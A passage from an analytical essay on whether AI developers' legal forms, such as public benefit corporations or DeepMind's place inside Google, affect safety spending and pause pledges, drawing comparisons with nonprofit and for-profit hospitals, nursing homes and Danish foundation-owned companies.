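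The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper, this gave the board more direct power over a dangerous model than Anthropic's Trust has. But Google never named the board's members, and according to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met only once, in 2015.

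The founders then spent years trying to get a separate legal structure. Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had considered a structure used by nonprofits, because they did not think a single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told employees that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

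DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt that year. If DeepMind had left Google, it would have had to raise hundreds of millions of pounds a year from other investors. OpenAI faced the same problem and created a for-profit subsidiary to solve it. DeepMind gave up its independence by staying at Google, but its researchers did not have to raise the money themselves.

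### DeepMind's safety research without a protective form

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models that Google puts in its products. If safety research depends on a protective legal form, it should have declined after the merger, when commercial pressure rose and DeepMind's founders had already failed to win autonomy.

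*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), by Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, reports that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, or about 90% in total. Kokotajlo estimates that OpenAI had meanwhile lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff.

The growth figures come from the team itself and don't include a headcount, so the team may have been small and nearly doubled by hiring only a few people. The merger also made the whole organisation larger, so safety's share of the staff may have risen much less, or even fallen. Even so, a conventional company was expanding its long-term safety research team while a nonprofit-controlled one was losing such researchers, which is the opposite of what the legal form hypothesis predicts.

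The promise about military use did not last. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, as TIME reported that August. In February 2025, Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

Google kept paying for DeepMind's safety research, which is cheap for a company of its size and helps its products. It did not keep the terms that limited its control over DeepMind or its choice of customers. A safety mission without a legal form to protect it therefore seems to have preserved safety spending better than DeepMind's power to say no to Google. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of its executives.

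Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon doesn't clearly show that a PBC keeps such promises better. The institute lists Anthropic among the companies that gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Anthropic's founders also still run the company, whereas DeepMind's answer to Google. Anthropic's firmer stance could therefore come from its PBC status, its founders' control or their views.

### The shared retreat from pause pledges

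In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk and that its panel shares that concern. The panel's judgment of how much the changes matter may therefore be harsh, but readers can confirm the changes in the companies' published policies.

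Several companies now make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic broadened the clause that lets it loosen its safeguards in response to rivals in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

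The four companies are two PBCs, a mission-founded lab within a conventional corporation, and Meta, which has neither a safety mission nor a special legal form. Neither mission nor form was enough to prevent a retreat. A shared cause, such as competition or the lack of regulation, explains the retreat better. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both argued that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

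This doesn't prove that mission and form have no effect. Suppose the strength of each company's pledge were scored from 0 to 10. If a PBC's score fell from 9 to 6 and a conventional company's fell from 5 to 2, both would have retreated by the same amount, but the PBC's pledge would still be stronger. No one has scored the pledges this way before and after the changes.

The four retreats are also not independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, and companies that copied one another's promises may also have copied the exceptions. Counting retreats makes developers that never made such a pledge look steadier than they are, because they had no pledge to weaken.

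### Why a weaker pledge can leave safety budgets unchanged

A pledge to pause is a promise about what a company will do in an emergency, while safety investment is what it spends now. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-ten chance that its rules will require a pause next year, and a pause would cost it $5 billion in sales. The pledge then has an expected cost of $500 million, none of which appears in the safety budget. If the developer drops the pledge and spends another $100 million on safety research, its safety investment rises even though it is now less willing to pause.

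Dropping a pledge could still reduce investment later. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, because it needed stronger safeguards before launching more capable models. A team whose work can delay a launch has a strong claim on staff and chips. The roadmap's voluntary goals may give safety teams less bargaining power, though Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will put similar pressure on the company.

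So far there is no clear sign of a fall in safety investment. In early 2026, Anthropic was publishing safety papers at about the same rate as in 2025. Papers appear months after the work behind them, so this rate mostly reflects decisions made before the policy changed. Safety received 6% of research computing power in July, but there is no earlier figure for comparison.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic connect its promises to its resources by committing to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. They consider this relatively cheap, and unlike a pause, it would not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without adding such a minimum.

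## Nonprofits and benefit corporations in other industries

Nine developers and two companies that changed legal form are too few to show whether legal form matters on average. In health care, thousands of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and nursing homes compete for the same patients, and government agencies collect data on their staffing and patient deaths. Benefit corporations and the Danish companies owned by foundations look more like Anthropic and OpenAI, but research on them has hardly measured safety.

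### Staffing in nursing homes

On average, nonprofit nursing homes have more staff than for-profit ones. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003 and pooled the most common measures. Nonprofit homes scored 11% higher on the number or training of their staff, and their residents received about 25 more minutes of nursing a day. Pressure ulcers, which good nursing can prevent, were about 8% less common. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer regulatory violations, but those differences could be due to chance.

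The results vary widely around these averages. In 40 studies, all statistically significant results favoured nonprofit homes, in three all such results favoured for-profit homes, and the rest were less consistent. Comondore and colleagues found that location, period and the quality of the statistical adjustments did not explain the variation. All but one of the studies behind the pooled staffing figure came from the United States. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes.

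Price may explain part of the gap, since some for-profit homes may have been selling a cheaper service. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used audits of all 10,168 German homes and found lower quality at for-profit homes in five of six categories, but those homes also charged about 10% less.

The main weakness of these comparisons is that the homes differ in more than legal form. If churches tend to open homes in towns where nurses are easy to hire, nonprofit homes will have more nurses even if their legal form has no effect. Residents also differ, because families with more money or better information may choose different homes.

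Two American studies used distance to account for differences between residents. People usually pick a home nearby, so whether the nearest one is nonprofit or for-profit is partly a matter of chance. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) reports that both studies, which covered almost 14,000 homes, found more hospital admissions among residents of for-profit homes. One also found worse mobility and pain. This method makes the residents comparable, but the homes could still differ in ways unrelated to their legal form.

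### Hospitals that became for-profit

Studies of conversions are stronger evidence because, like the histories of OpenAI and xAI, they compare an organisation with its own past. A hospital's location and much of its local market stay the same when it converts, and researchers can also compare it with many similar hospitals that didn't convert.

Studies of hospital conversions have to account for why each hospital converted. Nonprofit hospitals often become for-profit after years of financial trouble. A hospital that was already cutting 5% of its nurses every year would probably have kept cutting them under any legal form. But a buyer might bring money and better managers, and the hospital could then improve for reasons that have little to do with its new legal form.

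Three studies handle this problem in different ways. In *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (2002), Picone, Chou and Sloan measured trends for years before each conversion. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha matched converting hospitals with 631 similar ones, in a study summarised in Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014). In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (2024), Herpfer, Lin and Maturana used changes in state law.

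| Study | Period | Conversions to for-profit | Patients' outcomes | Staff and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picone and colleagues | 1984–1995 | 133 | Deaths within a year of admission rose by 9 percentage points, then fell back | Employment and pay fell, then partly recovered |
| Joynt, Orav and Jha | 2003–2010 | 237 | No significant change in deaths | No sign of worse nurse staffing |
| Herpfer and colleagues | 1991–2019 | 509 | Patient satisfaction fell | Less emergency care, fewer social work services |

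Picone and colleagues found that death rates were steady before hospitals converted to for-profit status and rose in the two years afterward, when staffing was lowest. They suggest that new managers cut too deeply, then eased the cuts once they saw the results. Disruption alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because hospitals that converted away from for-profit status had none. But the estimate is based on only 2,592 admissions to the converting hospitals, and the true rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 percentage points.

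Joynt and colleagues' results are more reassuring. Hospitals that converted to for-profit status raised their profit margins by 1.8 percentage points more than matched hospitals did, without measurable harm to patients. In *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha told the Harvard Gazette that focusing on profit status "is a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care. The study's main gap is that it had no reliable way to measure charity care, as The Incidental Economist points out in *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*

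The studies may disagree about deaths because they cover different periods. Joynt and colleagues note that the conversions of the 1990s came before national programmes that monitor hospital quality. If public monitoring explains the difference, disclosure rules could protect patients whatever a hospital's legal form.

Herpfer and colleagues have the largest sample and deal best with the problem of financial distress. About half the states passed laws that made conversions harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. Suppose such a law stops 5% of a state's hospitals from converting, and average emergency spending in the state is $500 per bed higher as a result. If the law had no other effect, the whole increase comes from that 5%, so converting would have reduced those hospitals' emergency spending by an average of $500 divided by 0.05, or $10,000 per bed.

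Herpfer and colleagues found with this method that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes, which pays hospitals poorly) and performed more profitable surgery. The method fails if the laws affected hospitals other than through conversions. They found no sign that the laws changed local competition or reduced mergers in general, which makes such effects less likely but doesn't rule them out.

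### More pressure for profit under the same legal form

Ownership can affect safety even when legal form stays the same. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and try to make them more profitable within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 American nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. All the homes were for-profit, so the purchases changed their owners and financial incentives but not that status.

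For short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the risk of death during the stay or the next 90 days by 11%. A simpler estimate was only 2%, because the homes took in healthier patients after the purchase. Nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%, and interest payments more than tripled. The study's main weakness is that private equity firms choose which homes to buy. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the homes were getting worse before the purchase, but other homes might have responded differently to being bought.

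The closest parallel in AI is a developer that stays a PBC while its investors gain more influence or expect higher returns. A comparison of legal forms would miss that change. A 3% cut in hours would also be hard to see in the rough staff counts available for AI developers.

### What benefit corporations do after they adopt the form

Research on benefit corporations mostly covers who adopts the form and who invests in it. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) studied venture capital investment in public benefit corporations (PBCs). They concluded that investors were coming to see PBCs as able to earn an acceptable return, but that PBC status itself may be a secondary factor in investors' decisions. They expected investment to stay mainly in small, new companies in the medium term. Anthropic and OpenAI have since become very large exceptions.

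Investors who accept PBC status may believe that a public purpose helps a business, or they may expect the status not to cost them money. Investment data can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show what the companies did with the money.

Compliance with reporting duties is a more direct test of conduct, and early compliance was poor. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, J. Haskell Murray (2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had published the report they owed. Most early benefit corporations were small, and some may not have known about the duty. A listed company with lawyers and a public profile is much more likely to comply, but the Delaware rules would still allow its report to omit how much staff and computing power it devotes to safety.

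There appears to be no large study of whether companies spend more on safety, or any other public benefit, after becoming PBCs. Such a study would have to account for self-selection, since founders who already care about a public purpose are the most likely to choose the form. Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees with Dorff that benefit statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo argues that, at best, they help companies that already want to behave responsibly. Dammann (2024) similarly argues in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* that the default rules weaken a listed PBC's commitment to its stated benefit.

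If Joo is right, PBC status should make little difference at a company whose leaders don't care about safety. That is consistent with xAI's 13 months as a PBC. At Anthropic, PBC status might help leaders defend a decision they already wanted to make.

### Danish companies owned by foundations

The closest parallel to the OpenAI Foundation is the industrial foundation, a nonprofit that owns a business. Industrial foundations are common in Denmark, where they control companies as large as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% to 10% of Denmark's economic activity and most of its investment in research and development. A nonprofit can therefore control a large business that depends on research.

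*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies had more stable owners and survived longer. They also borrowed less, with owners' capital covering 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at the other companies.

Foundation-owned companies differed little from others in long-term behaviour. Thomsen and colleagues measured this with an index from 0 to 1 that combines measures of investment, employment and finance. Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46. Companies in the sample typically differed from the average by about 0.13, so the gap between the two groups is about a sixth of that.

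The study's main weakness is again self-selection. A founder who gives a company to a foundation so that it will last probably ran it cautiously beforehand. The index also includes no measure of safety, and a company can invest for the long term in a dangerous product.

Danish foundations also have a different purpose from OpenAI's. Thomsen and colleagues describe preserving the company as an industrial foundation's most important goal. That goal gives a foundation good reason to prevent an accident that could destroy the business, but it would also be a reason to oppose a pause in AI training that threatened the company's survival. The OpenAI Foundation's duty is to its mission, so in principle it could let the company shrink.

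### Competition and the need for capital

Legal form may matter less in AI than in health care because all nine frontier developers are for-profit companies or parts of them. Ronald and colleagues report that where for-profit nursing homes dominate, some nonprofit homes act like commercial competitors and put revenue ahead of quality. Herpfer and colleagues likewise argue that competition forces nonprofit hospitals to pursue profitable work. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with some of the world's richest companies, so they are even less able to ignore revenue.

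Nonprofits can also influence their for-profit competitors. In regions where public and nonprofit nursing homes dominate, for-profit homes tend to be better too, perhaps because they have to meet a higher standard. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's.

The need for capital is a bigger obstacle to applying the Danish results. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) warns that foundation-owned companies may run short of capital if they can't sell shares to the public. The companies Thomsen and colleagues studied averaged 817 employees and could often grow by reinvesting profits. A frontier developer needs tens of billions of dollars within a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI raised money by selling shares to outside investors, which exposed them to much of the investor pressure that a Danish foundation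 can avoid.

### Hidden quality and harm to outsiders

The health care results apply best to safety work that customers can't see. Picone and colleagues expected for-profit hospitals to protect visible quality and cut what outsiders couldn't easily monitor. They found the clearest increase in deaths up to a year after admission, when few people would blame the hospital. The results in *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* fit this pattern. Slightly fewer heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26%) than at nonprofit ones (6.53%), but more for-profit patients had to return unexpectedly within 30 days.

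AI customers face the same problem with safety testing, and Hansmann's theory predicts that legal form matters most where buyers have this problem. Public ratings might reduce it, as they may have done for hospitals, but only if they measure the right things. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 agencies that changed owners. Their star ratings rose by almost half a star over three years, as several self-reported measures improved, but their patients went to hospital just as often. Only 60 moved from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit, so this is evidence about ratings more than about legal form. AI ratings also rely heavily on what companies disclose.

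Poor care in a nursing home harms its residents, who can in theory leave or complain, although many are too frail to do so. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developer. Even a perfectly informed customer might not pay enough to protect other people.

For that reason, emergency care is a better parallel than nursing care. Emergency rooms serve many people who can't pay, and hospitals cut this service after they converted. Nearby nonprofit hospitals then treated more emergency patients. This suggests that legal form could matter more for AI risks to the public than the nursing home results imply.

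But PBCs lack a tax exemption, which was one of the main things that held nonprofit hospitals to their mission. Herpfer and colleagues point out that the services hospitals cut were ones they had needed to provide to keep their exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are taxed like ordinary companies, so they would lose no tax benefit by cutting safety research. Converted hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees. A PBC could make a similar change without changing its legal form.

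### How large an effect to expect

An effect as large as the one in nursing homes would be too small to detect in AI. If OpenAI would have 180 safety staff as a conventional corporation and its legal form added 11%, it would have 200, the approximate number Kolter gave in court. A slightly different definition of safety work could easily change that count by 20 people. By the available estimates, the share of staff working on alignment and interpretability is more than twice as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, although both are PBCs. A legal form effect of 11% would explain very little of a gap that size.
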